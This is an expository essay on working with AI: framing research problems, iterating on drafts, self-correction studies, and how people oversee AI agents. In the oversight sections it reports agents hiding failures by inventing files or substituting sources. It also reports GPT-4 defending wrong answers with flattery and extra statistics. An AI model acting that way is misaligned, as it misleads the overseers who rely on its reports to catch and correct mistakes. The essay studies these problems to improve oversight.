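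Even when a problem is well defined, a person may have to keep the AI working on it. Willison (2026) quotes the prompts that Anthropic researchers used when Claude Mythos was looking for weaknesses in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the encryption method AES. In these prompts, the researchers complain that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and so don't try, refuse to let Claude change the targets, and insist on a publishable result. The prompts mostly repeat the question and the standard of success, and contain little cryptography.

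In another project, on the Riemann zeta function, the person set the task and then mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude did not complete the task but found a different new result along the way. According to Anthropic, Claude had subagents look for counterexamples and search 54 papers to check whether the result was already known. It then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Recognising that an unplanned result is worth reporting is part of choosing the question, so this case counts against the idea that only people can do that. But it is a single case, selected by the company that sells the model.

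### When the question is open-ended

In much research, nobody can say in advance exactly what a successful answer would look like. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The researchers who wrote those papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to find an answer and write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

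The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But the original authors gave the two resulting papers scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

The agents made poor decisions about what to do next. They dropped promising ideas after testing them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. One had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

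The agents had a standard of success, because the researchers had given them a conference review form and access to AI reviewers. The agents' own reviews never recommended accepting either paper, and they raised many of the faults the human graders later found. The agents needed to rethink the experiments, but they only added caveats and narrowed their claims. The researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. A clear standard is therefore of limited use if the agent doesn't change direction when its work falls short.

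Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test with a more precise goal. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the models' best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. Epoch had already chosen the question and defined success, so what the models lacked was a good enough idea of how to proceed.

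Differences between the tests can explain why these results seem to conflict with the mathematical ones. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof every time, which forces the system to try something else. An agent that runs a weak experiment and treats the result as an answer gets no such correction. The mathematical results also came from internal models, some of them newer than those in the two research tests. Google and Anthropic chose which successes to publish, whereas the two research tests had tasks fixed in advance and results reported regardless of outcome. One research test covered only two papers and the other a single technique, so the evidence supports a modest conclusion that, as of mid-2026, agents still needed a person to steer research in which failure is hard to recognise.

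### Which parts of framing can a person hand over?

Much of framing a problem is finding things out, and AI can take over a lot of that. An agent with access to a company's files can look up the price of its cheapest bicycle. A model can interview a user as a doctor interviews a patient, which would help people who don't know which details matter. It can also suggest problems nobody had thought of, and software can rewrite a vague prompt. If a model learns to do these things well, the same human brief will add less.

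How far this can go depends on where the missing information is. The market report needs several kinds:

| What the AI needs to know | Where the answer is | Can the AI get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's prices, sales and production limits | In its files | Yes, with access |
| That charts must be readable and figures need sources | In general professional practice | Yes, from training or a standing instruction |
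| That the finance director distrusts the Polish distributor | In somebody's head | Only if it asks the right person, who must be willing to say |
| How large a loss the company would accept to enter Poland | Nowhere, until the board decides | It can set out the options, but the board has to choose |

The last row differs from the others because there is no fact for the AI to discover. The AI might predict from the minutes of past meetings that the board would accept a loss of €2 million, and the prediction might be a good one. But the board is free to decide on €500,000, and a report based on the higher figure would then answer the wrong question. Better models will make better predictions of what people want, but people can change their minds, and different people in the same company may want different things. Someone with the authority to choose has to decide which to pursue.

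The AI should ask a question only when asking saves time on average. Suppose a question takes the manager 3 minutes to answer, and a wrong assumption would waste an hour on a draft she has to reject. Asking then saves time if the chance of a wrong assumption is above 3/60, or 5%. The AI can safely guess which currency she wants, but it should ask whether the report is about commuters or tourists. If she might not notice the wrong assumption and it would lose the company 72 hours, the threshold falls below 0.1%, so almost any doubt justifies a question.

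This only works if the AI recognises when it is making an assumption, and the models in the snowball experiment often did not. The manager can compensate by asking it to list its assumptions before it starts, so that she only has to correct the wrong ones. She may not be able to settle some of them until she sees a draft, such as how much detail the board needs or how much risk she is willing to recommend.

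## Does working in rounds with AI improve the result?

Working in rounds means judging a draft, giving a correction and asking again. It improves the result when a round gives the model something it did not already have. Otherwise the next draft may be no better than the last and can be worse.

### What a round can add

A round can add one or more of three things:

- *New information from the person*, such as a fact about the company or a reason why the draft is wrong.
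- *An outside test*, such as running a program or comparing a figure with the accounts.
- *Another sample from the model*. The user asks it to try again or check its work, but gives it nothing new to go on.

Suppose the AI's draft of the market report puts the break-even point in Poland at two years instead of four because it leaves out value added tax. Entering the market costs €1.8 million, and the company expects to sell 1,000 bicycles a year at a shop price of €2,400. Each costs €1,500 to build and ship, so the draft uses a margin of €900. But the shop price includes 23% Polish value added tax, so the company receives only €1,951 per bicycle and keeps €451 after costs. The board's limit is three years, so the draft should recommend against entering the market, but it recommends going ahead.

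The manager can correct this by telling the AI that the price includes tax. If she doesn't know what is wrong, she can still discover that something is by having the AI apply the same method to the company's German shops. The calculated revenue will be 19% above the figure in the accounts, because German tax is 19%. If she only asks "Are you sure?", the AI will probably recheck the arithmetic, which is correct. It might think of tax this time, but it is likely to overlook it again for the same reason as before.

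Running the model again is more useful for catching occasional slips than consistent errors. If a model gets a sum wrong in one run out of ten, a second run will usually give a different answer and expose the mistake. If it makes the same false assumption in nine runs out of ten, a second run will usually repeat it, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

### When the model has only its own answer to go on

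Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had models revise their own answers without new information or outside tests. The effect on accuracy is the share of answers that go from wrong to right, minus the share that go from right to wrong. These are four of their results:

| Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
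|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logic puzzles | 32.5% | 2.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, multiple-choice reasoning | 15.5% | 9.8% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 12.8% | 13.3% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 10.6% | 9.3% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

The logic puzzles, like 3-SAT problems, are hard to solve but easy to check, one condition at a time. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on them, on average. On the other tasks in the table, models made many good answers worse while fixing bad ones. Across about 23 types of reasoning question, revision tended to help more where answers were easier to verify.

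Parts of a market report resemble the puzzles, although Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing. A model can check by itself conditions such as whether the columns of a table add up or whether every figure has a source. There is no similar list of conditions for deciding whether Poland is a good market.

A better model may gain less from this kind of revision. The Gemini Pro models improved only slightly on most tasks, perhaps because they made fewer mistakes at first or had already checked their work while reasoning. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose remaining errors are deeper.

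### When there is a test to run

Programmers can run the code and give the model the error message. Even then, the benefit of each further attempt falls quickly. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, studied 18 models on short programming problems and found that most lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. They describe the effectiveness of attempt *t* as

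E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first try and λ is the rate of decay. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ is 0.46, so each attempt achieves about 63% of what the one before it did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, λ is 1.33, and each attempt achieves only 26%.

As with failed drafts, some decline is unavoidable because the remaining cases are the hard ones. The models are also old. The strongest of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 94% of the problems on the first try, which left too little data to fit a curve.

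A failed attempt can also lead a model to repeat the mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), all six small models tested were more likely to write a failed command again when the transcript included the command and its error message. Most of the effect came from the command itself. The error message sometimes helped, but not enough to offset the command's effect.

### What users do in longer conversations

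In Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026), users iterated in 85.7% of 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January, meaning that they built on earlier answers to refine their work. A Claude model checked each conversation for 11 behaviours, such as clarifying the goal or asking the model to explain its reasoning. These are the behaviours visible in a chat, out of 24 that Dakan and Feller list under four competencies.

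Conversations with iteration averaged 2.67 other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in those without it. Users who iterated were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning and 4 times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic advises people to treat the first response as a starting point.

The index can't show that this advice improves anyone's work, because it is correlational and counts behaviours, not the quality of results. People with harder tasks may both iterate more and question answers more. Questioning an answer in the chat also requires sending another message, which may explain part of the link. The sample contains only conversations with several exchanges, so the 85.7% figure does not apply to all use.

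In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document or a program. Here, users gave more direction but did less visible checking:

| Behaviour | Difference from other conversations |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Iterating | +9.7 |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

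The work may have seemed finished because it looked polished. Anthropic also suggests that users may have tested the programs elsewhere, or that facts mattered less in these tasks. Whatever the reason, a person can go through many rounds without checking much. The manager, for example, could spend five rounds on the layout of her report without asking what happened to the tax.

### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

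Results, as well as behaviour, are available from an experiment with 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Steven Randazzo is the first author of the study, and Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, give the team's own account of it. Each consultant received interview notes and business data about a fictional company, and had to recommend one of its three brands for investment in a memo to the chief executive. All of them could use GPT-4 as they wished. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 interactions and found three styles of work:

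| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Use of AI | Throughout, with constant back-and-forth | For chosen parts | For the whole task |
| Accuracy of the recommendation | Below centaurs | Highest | Below centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of the memo | About equal to centaurs | About equal to cyborgs | Lowest |
| Skills gained | Working with AI | Knowledge of the subject | None |

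Cyborgs decided what to do but let the AI shape much of how they did it. They split the task into steps, supplied more data and challenged the answers. Centaurs kept control of both what to do and how to do it. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators often put all the data into one or two prompts, and 44% of them submitted the output unchanged.

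The cyborgs worked through the most rounds with the AI, but the centaurs were right more often. A centaur who does the calculation in Excel can compare the model's answer with a result that doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the data. When a cyborg asks the model to redo its own analysis, the new answer may be only another sample from the same model rather than an independent check.

However, the consultants chose their own styles. The centaurs may already have been better analysts, and there were only about 34 of them. The ranking may also depend on the task. In the jagged frontier study, GPT-4 lowered consultants' accuracy on a similar case. If the model tends to recommend the wrong brand, people who rely on it least for the analysis will do best. With a model that solves the case, self-automators might be the most accurate, although they would still learn little.

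Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that Kellogg, one of the researchers, wants organisations to structure work so that employees develop both subject knowledge and skill with AI. Kellogg's co-author Lifshitz would reserve full automation for repetitive, low-risk tasks.

### How a self-check can make a wrong answer more convincing

Some "cyborgs", people who work back and forth with AI throughout a task, followed common advice and asked GPT-4 to check its own work. Candelon and colleagues report that GPT-4's confident justifications sometimes convinced these users of wrong answers.

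A related study by several of the same researchers examined such exchanges, using 4,339 prompts from 72 of the firm's consultants. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, when challenged, GPT-4 added statistics supporting its original recommendation. When consultants persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the same conclusion. Further questions produced a wider mix of arguments.

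Someone who receives three justifications from the same AI may feel that she has three pieces of evidence, which is another case of correlation neglect. Suppose the manager starts from even odds on a yes-or-no question, and the AI's answer raises the chance of yes to 70%. She asks it to check, and it confirms its answer. If she treats the confirmation as independent evidence of equal strength, she will move to 84%, and a second confirmation will take her to 93%. But if the AI would have defended a wrong answer just as confidently, she should have stayed at 70%.

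Asking a model to check its own answer is informative only if it responds differently when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that gives up its answer at every objection is therefore no more useful as a checker than one that never does. Asking for the figures behind an answer is better than asking for reassurance, because a manager can check the figures against a source outside the chat.

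Downes, a critic of the persuasion study, points out that it used GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that the business case has a single correct answer. If it doesn't, some of what the researchers call persuasion may be the model reasonably defending a valid view. Newer models may also respond differently when challenged. How often a model's confident confirmation is wrong varies by model, but counting one source several times is a problem with any of them.

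### Do ideas get better over successive rounds?

Rounds might be more useful for brainstorming, where there is no single right answer for a model to defend. Roger Beaty, Clin Lai and colleagues at Penn State randomly assigned people to work with another person or with GPT-4o, forming 68 human pairs and 72 human-AI pairs. The partners took turns listing unusual uses for common objects, such as a brick, and writing short stories.

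Human pairs came up with about 10 uses per object, and people working with AI came up with about 12 (McAuliffe, 2026, *Q&A*). The AI's ideas were about four times as long, at 13 words compared with three. People with AI at first seemed to produce more original ideas, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

Human pairs produced more diverse ideas than human-AI pairs. Diversity rose over time in both groups, but more consistently in human pairs, so their lead grew. The AI's contributions don't fully explain the gap, because people's own ideas were also less diverse when their partner was an AI. Lai suggests that they may have been less engaged. The study's abstract, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, likewise reports that working with AI harmed people's own creative responses compared with working with another person.

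The experiment compared two kinds of partner, so it doesn't show whether people with AI did better than they would have alone. It also tested a single older model on short tasks. At Procter & Gamble, one person with AI did about as well as two people without it, but experts there rated the quality of finished business solutions rather than the variety of ideas.

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a game where players tried to guess a hidden word. Players received a score for how close each guess was in meaning, and saw the best guess so far. Groups that mixed people and AI outperformed groups of only people or only AI, and their guesses stayed highly diverse. The two tasks differ in many ways, but one difference is that the players got outside feedback in every round, while the brainstorming partners had nothing to show them which ideas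 were worth building on.

For a brainstorm, the manager could therefore have colleagues list ideas together first, then use AI to add to the list. The Penn State experiment did not include this order, so it is a suggestion to test.

### What repeated editing does to a document

In each round of editing, the model can also damage parts that were already right. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back together. Any difference from the original is an error. The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, with up to ten such pairs in a row.

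| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |

A few bad rounds, in which models lost 10 points or more, caused about 80% of the total damage. In some other rounds, models left the document almost intact, so five clean edits are weak evidence that the sixth will be clean. Longer documents were damaged more, but 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly.

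The test used demanding edits, and nobody corrected anything between them, so a careful user making small changes should lose much less. Results also improved quickly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and the test predates the models of late 2026. But the most capable models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it, and corruption such as a changed figure is harder to notice than missing text.

### When to stop, start again or finish by hand

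Another round makes sense while the manager has a new fact to give or a test to run, and while her corrections still change the draft. If the AI accepts a correction but its next draft is still based on the same misunderstanding, she should start over. The snowball experiment suggested the same, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives this advice for agents, whose plans and half-finished files still contain the early misreading.

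Several tests on programming support a fresh start, though the gains vary:

- Adnan and Kuhn found that clearing the conversation at a well-chosen point could restore some of a model's success at debugging.
- In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a model solved 219 and 222 exercises in two runs with a fresh conversation after several failures, compared with 215 to 217 when it kept the old one.
- In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents with a fresh conversation made faster progress on existing code at first, but usually ended close to those that continued.
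- *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports mixed results. In one comparison across three models, clearing the conversation changed the score by at most three problems out of 40, while in another it raised one model's programming score by 15 percentage points in all three runs.

Starting a new conversation doesn't remove errors already in the document. Laban and colleagues ran every edit in a new session, and errors still accumulated because each session received the previous output. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), most coding agents scored 22 to 40 points lower when they built on their own earlier work than when they extended a correct version. The manager should keep the last version she has checked and start the new conversation from that, leaving out the abandoned drafts.

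The case for finishing by hand gets stronger as the draft improves. The threshold for handing over a task, the time a try takes divided by the time it could save, applies to each further round too. Suppose a round takes 30 minutes, because she has to write the correction and then reread the report in case the AI has changed something else:

| Time needed to finish by hand | Chance of success that justifies another round |
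|---|---|
| 4 hours | above 12.5% |
| 2 hours | above 25% |
| 1 hour | above 50% |
| 30 minutes or less | never |

Early on, even an unpromising round can be worth trying. Near the end, the writer can fix three sentences herself faster than she can explain what is wrong with them. She can make less promising rounds worth trying by asking for changes to one passage at a time and having ordinary software mark every difference from the previous version. If that cuts a round to 5 minutes, another round is worthwhile on a repair that would take her 30 minutes, as long as its chance of success is above about 17%. That chance depends on the model, so she will have to relearn it by trial and error when the model changes.

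## When does human checking catch what AI gets wrong?

A person checking an AI's work catches a mistake only if she examines the part that is wrong, recognises the mistake and can stop the result from going out. This is hard even with a single draft. Agents produce more than anyone can read, so their users also have to decide which parts to examine.

### What a checker needs

Take the draft of the market report that forgot Polish value added tax. To catch this mistake, the manager needs four things:

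- *Time.* If she has twenty minutes for ten pages, she will read the summary and skim the tables.
- *Competence.* She has to know that shop prices in Poland include tax, or know enough about retail to wonder.
- *Evidence independent of the AI's own account.* The accounts of the company's German shops qualify, but the AI's explanation of its own figures does not.
- *Power to reject.* If the sales director has already promised the board a positive report, she may find the mistake and still be unable to hold the report back.

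A checker has to examine the passage, recognise the mistake and get it corrected, so the success rates for these steps multiply. If she examines 80% of the passages that contain a serious mistake, recognises 70% of the mistakes in them, and gets 90% of those corrected, then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%, of the serious mistakes are corrected. With enough time to examine every passage, she would still get only 63% corrected, because extra time doesn't help her recognise mistakes she lacks the knowledge to spot.

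Rules for AI often take these conditions for granted. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that overseers of high-risk systems can interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do this at every decision.

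### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A related problem is anchoring, where people who see the AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. Users also take fluent writing or citations as a sign that the content is right, according to studies that Mitchell and colleagues review.

Professionals can be misled by AI too. In the jagged frontier experiment, using GPT-4 made consultants less accurate on the kind of problem they solve for a living. But the researchers didn't control what GPT-4 told each consultant, so time wasted on the tool may have contributed to the lower accuracy, along with accepting wrong advice. A cleaner trial would compare professionals given advice containing deliberate errors with others given correct advice or none.

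In ChatBench and in the datasets used to test the tiebreak rule, people made the opposite mistake and trusted the AI too little.

Part of the difference may come from when people saw the AI's answer. The ChatBench workers had already answered each question themselves, whereas the students who audited a shopping chatbot saw the AI's verdict first and usually accepted it. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

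If order does matter, a checker should write down her own view before she sees the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for overseers of agents and call it pre-commitment. A doctor who fully diagnoses every case before looking at the AI's diagnosis saves no time, so pre-commitment is more practical for single figures. If the manager had guessed that Poland would take four years to break even, she would have questioned the draft's figure of two years. She might dislike the extra step, though, as some early evidence suggests that users prefer systems without such safeguards.

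### Bainbridge's irony of automation

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" that applies to anyone who supervises a machine. Designers automate the tasks a machine handles well and leave people the tasks they could not automate, including stepping in when the machine fails. But because the machine does the routine work, people get less practice and know less about the current situation when they have to step in.

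Suppose the manager used to write 50 market reports a year, five of them difficult. An AI now writes the other 45 reliably. She still has to handle the five difficult ones, but she no longer writes the routine reports through which she learned what a normal market looks like.

In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in early studies of generative AI, where users moved from producing work to evaluating it. A reviewer has to work out from the code why each part of a program is there, which the person who wrote it already knows. One programmer reviewing generated code complained, "I don't see the error immediately". Others coped with the volume of suggestions by scanning for familiar keywords instead of reading them.

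In one experiment that Simkute and colleagues discuss, programmers used either Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, or ordinary autocomplete. Those using Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often, and were no faster when they succeeded. The researchers who ran the experiment attributed this to the effort of judging whether the generated code was correct, which often led participants into long, fruitless debugging.

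Models have improved a great deal since then, but a better model doesn't remove the problem Bainbridge described. If one output in five contains a mistake, a reviewer finds mistakes every day and expects more. If only one in 500 does, she may go for weeks without seeing any, and her attention will drift.

A better AI can make a reviewer worse at catching mistakes and still reduce the number she misses. Suppose she catches 80% of mistakes when a fifth of the outputs contain one, but only 20% when one output in 500 does. Out of 1,000 outputs, she misses 40 mistakes in the first case and fewer than two in the second. Bainbridge's argument matters most where even one missed mistake would be a disaster.

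### More output than anyone can read

Agents make it impossible to read everything. In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, described a company whose agents together work far more hours than its employees do. By August, the ratio was 6 to 1. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, picks out their estimates of how long an employee would need to read everything that his or her agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute:

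| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer could not keep up even without sleeping. These figures cover only reading, and checking a claim or a piece of code takes longer. But a checker doesn't need to read everything, because much of what an agent writes is intermediate steps and abandoned attempts.

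Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can get done. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports two figures from the study that support this: agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, and the share of employees' interactive sessions that went into managing agents rather than the work itself rose from 10% to 22%.

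The study calls this management "meta-work". It includes monitoring chains of agents that pass work to one another and building tools that show what agents are doing. Employees have also tried to automate it, for example with agents that sort other agents' requests or review their output. These agents can reduce how much people have to read, but somebody may also need to check an agent that summarises other agents' work.

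Hochstein notes that the study behind the 80% figure never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Instant replies would cut the same sessions to a fifth of their length, which could tempt a company to push its staff to respond faster. But a hasty approval can do much more harm than an idle agent, so a long queue of waiting agents may be a sign that people are taking their time over decisions.

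Agents are also bad at signalling which requests are urgent. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger. A person who can't tell from a request how urgent it is has to look at all of them, including the trivial ones.

All of this evidence comes from one company, which makes the agents and whose employees feel pressure to use them for everything. The limit on attention seems to exist elsewhere too. In Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, even users who had at some point run several agents at once spent more than 80% of their active time on a single one.

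*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce work faster than people can review it. Reviewers keep approving the work, so the process looks unchanged from the outside. This can go on for a long time before a serious failure gets through.

### From approving each step to watching

Users of AI agents have already changed how they supervise them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, such as changing a file or running a command. Users can instead let it act without asking and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

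| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic explains the apparent conflict between the two rows, more trust but also more interruptions, as a change in how users supervise the agent. A new user who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely has to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches, and steps in when necessary.

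Other factors could explain part of the change. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. Some may just have taken a while to change the default setting. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting, or better at supervising, from the start.

The rise in interruptions also doesn't show that people catch more mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interrupting, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or give it missing context in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns needed a correction and didn't get one, because users can't interrupt over problems they haven't noticed.

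Claude sometimes stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on those complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. These pauses help because the user doesn't have to spot the problem first. But an agent asks only when it has some sign of doubt, so an AI that simply assumes a shop price is all revenue won't ask whether that's right.

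Anthropic also studied individual actions, such as sending a message or running a program, taken by agents that other companies have built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical, but mistakes may also be harder to find later.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks the priority should be that someone is in a position to intervene. Anthropic sells these agents and benefits if people can run more of them, but its argument can be judged apart from that interest. The evidence relies heavily on programming, where users can run the result and see whether it works. The company acknowledges that the change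 may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking a result requires as much expertise as producing it.

### How agents can wear their overseers down

To intervene at the right moment, a person has to stay alert and understand what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of today's agents gradually destroys both abilities, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

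1. The user has several jobs at once. She pursues her own goal, grants permissions, judges whether each step is safe and tries to foresee its consequences.
2. The agent asks for approval again and again. Most requests are harmless, so she develops "approval fatigue" and stops reading them closely.
3. Quick, automatic judgement becomes a habit, and people find it hard to switch to slow, careful reasoning in the middle of a task.
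4. As she pays less attention, she understands less of what the agent has done, which makes it harder to step in when something goes wrong.

Experienced developers who supervised coding agents relied on two shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and they assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but agents can depart from their plans, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures by inventing files or substituting sources. An overseer who reads only the agent's summary therefore lacks independent evidence of what it did. She has to compare the summary with the record of the agent's actions, at least in a sample of cases.

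They also fear a feedback loop. Developers often use people's reactions to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever has a short, confident summary, training may reward agents for writing such summaries, which makes users read even less. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as approval counts as success whether or not anyone looked carefully.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and needs the user to follow a plan as it unfolds. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but explanations can be wrong too, and a tired person may not read them. A third objection is that better-trained models will make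 oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail.

The Claude Code data give the first objection some support because experienced users keep intervening, but they can't settle the matter without a count of missed mistakes. The opposing case is also incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment and rely on research into older kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own fatigue, and early studies of generative AI. These sources make it plausible that supervising agents wears people down, but they don't show how quickly or by how much. The feedback loop is still a prediction that nobody has traced in a deployed agent.

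### Fewer checks, in better places

The two sides disagree about how well people watch agents, but neither wants a person to approve everything. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include limiting what an agent may do without permission, requiring a stop before consequential actions, and reviewing a finished batch of work at once instead of step by step.

Checking only irreversible actions leaves a manager more time for each one. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take eight irreversible ones. A manager with two hours could spend fifteen minutes checking each of those eight, compared with about seven seconds per action if she checked all 1,000.

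The 0.8% is a rough guide, because Claude made the classification from individual actions without seeing the whole task, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering. Reversibility is also only half of what matters. A polite reply to a supplier is irreversible but seldom important, while a wrong sales forecast is easy to correct and could cost millions if nobody does. For the market report, the manager could sort actions like this:

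| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little at stake | Reformatting a table: the agent goes ahead and keeps a log | Answering a supplier's routine question: the agent goes ahead, and the manager reads a sample |
| Much at stake | Changing the sales forecast in the draft: the manager reviews all such changes together before the report goes out | Making an offer to a Polish distributor: the agent stops until the manager approves |

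The manager can correct the forecast at any time until the board acts on it, so one careful review just before the report goes out can replace twenty quick ones done while the agent is working. An earlier review is worthwhile if the agent will base a lot of further work on the forecast.

A check saves time on average if it takes less time than

(chance of a mistake) × (share of mistakes it catches) × (hours lost to a missed mistake).

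If one action in 100 is wrong and a check catches 80% of mistakes, a three-minute check is worthwhile when a missed mistake would waste more than about six hours. By this measure, approving each change to a table is a waste of time, because a mistake there takes ten minutes to repair. An offer that could lose the company 72 hours of work would justify a check of up to half an hour.

The agent should not decide alone which actions are important. If it doesn't recognize that a message commits the company to a price, it won't stop before sending the message. A fixed list is safer, such as one requiring approval for any payment, any deletion and any message to someone outside the company. The list will sometimes stop the agent unnecessarily, but ordinary software can enforce it without understanding the task.

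Whether fewer checks are better also depends on what people do with the attention they save. They might examine the important actions more carefully or stop watching altogether. A company can find out by planting known mistakes in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted mistakes "canaries" and suggest giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. The manager could run this test with two groups of colleagues, one approving every step and the other only the important ones.

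They also suggest warning signs that are easier to measure. Reviewers may be losing focus if they spend less and less time on each approval while approving as much as before, or if they spend no more time on complicated actions than on simple ones. But both measures involve watching employees, and a company could misuse the data to judge their performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also learn to leave a page open without reading it. Planted mistakes are harder to game, because reviewers can score well only by finding them.

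Incentives matter as much as placement. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of reports her team finishes has a reason to approve them. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore not let anyone who benefits from an approval give it, and would stop rewarding reviewers for volume.

### What a proof can replace

For some work, a machine can do all the checking. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps written in a language that a computer can verify. A small program called a proof checker rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before it. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect the result. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

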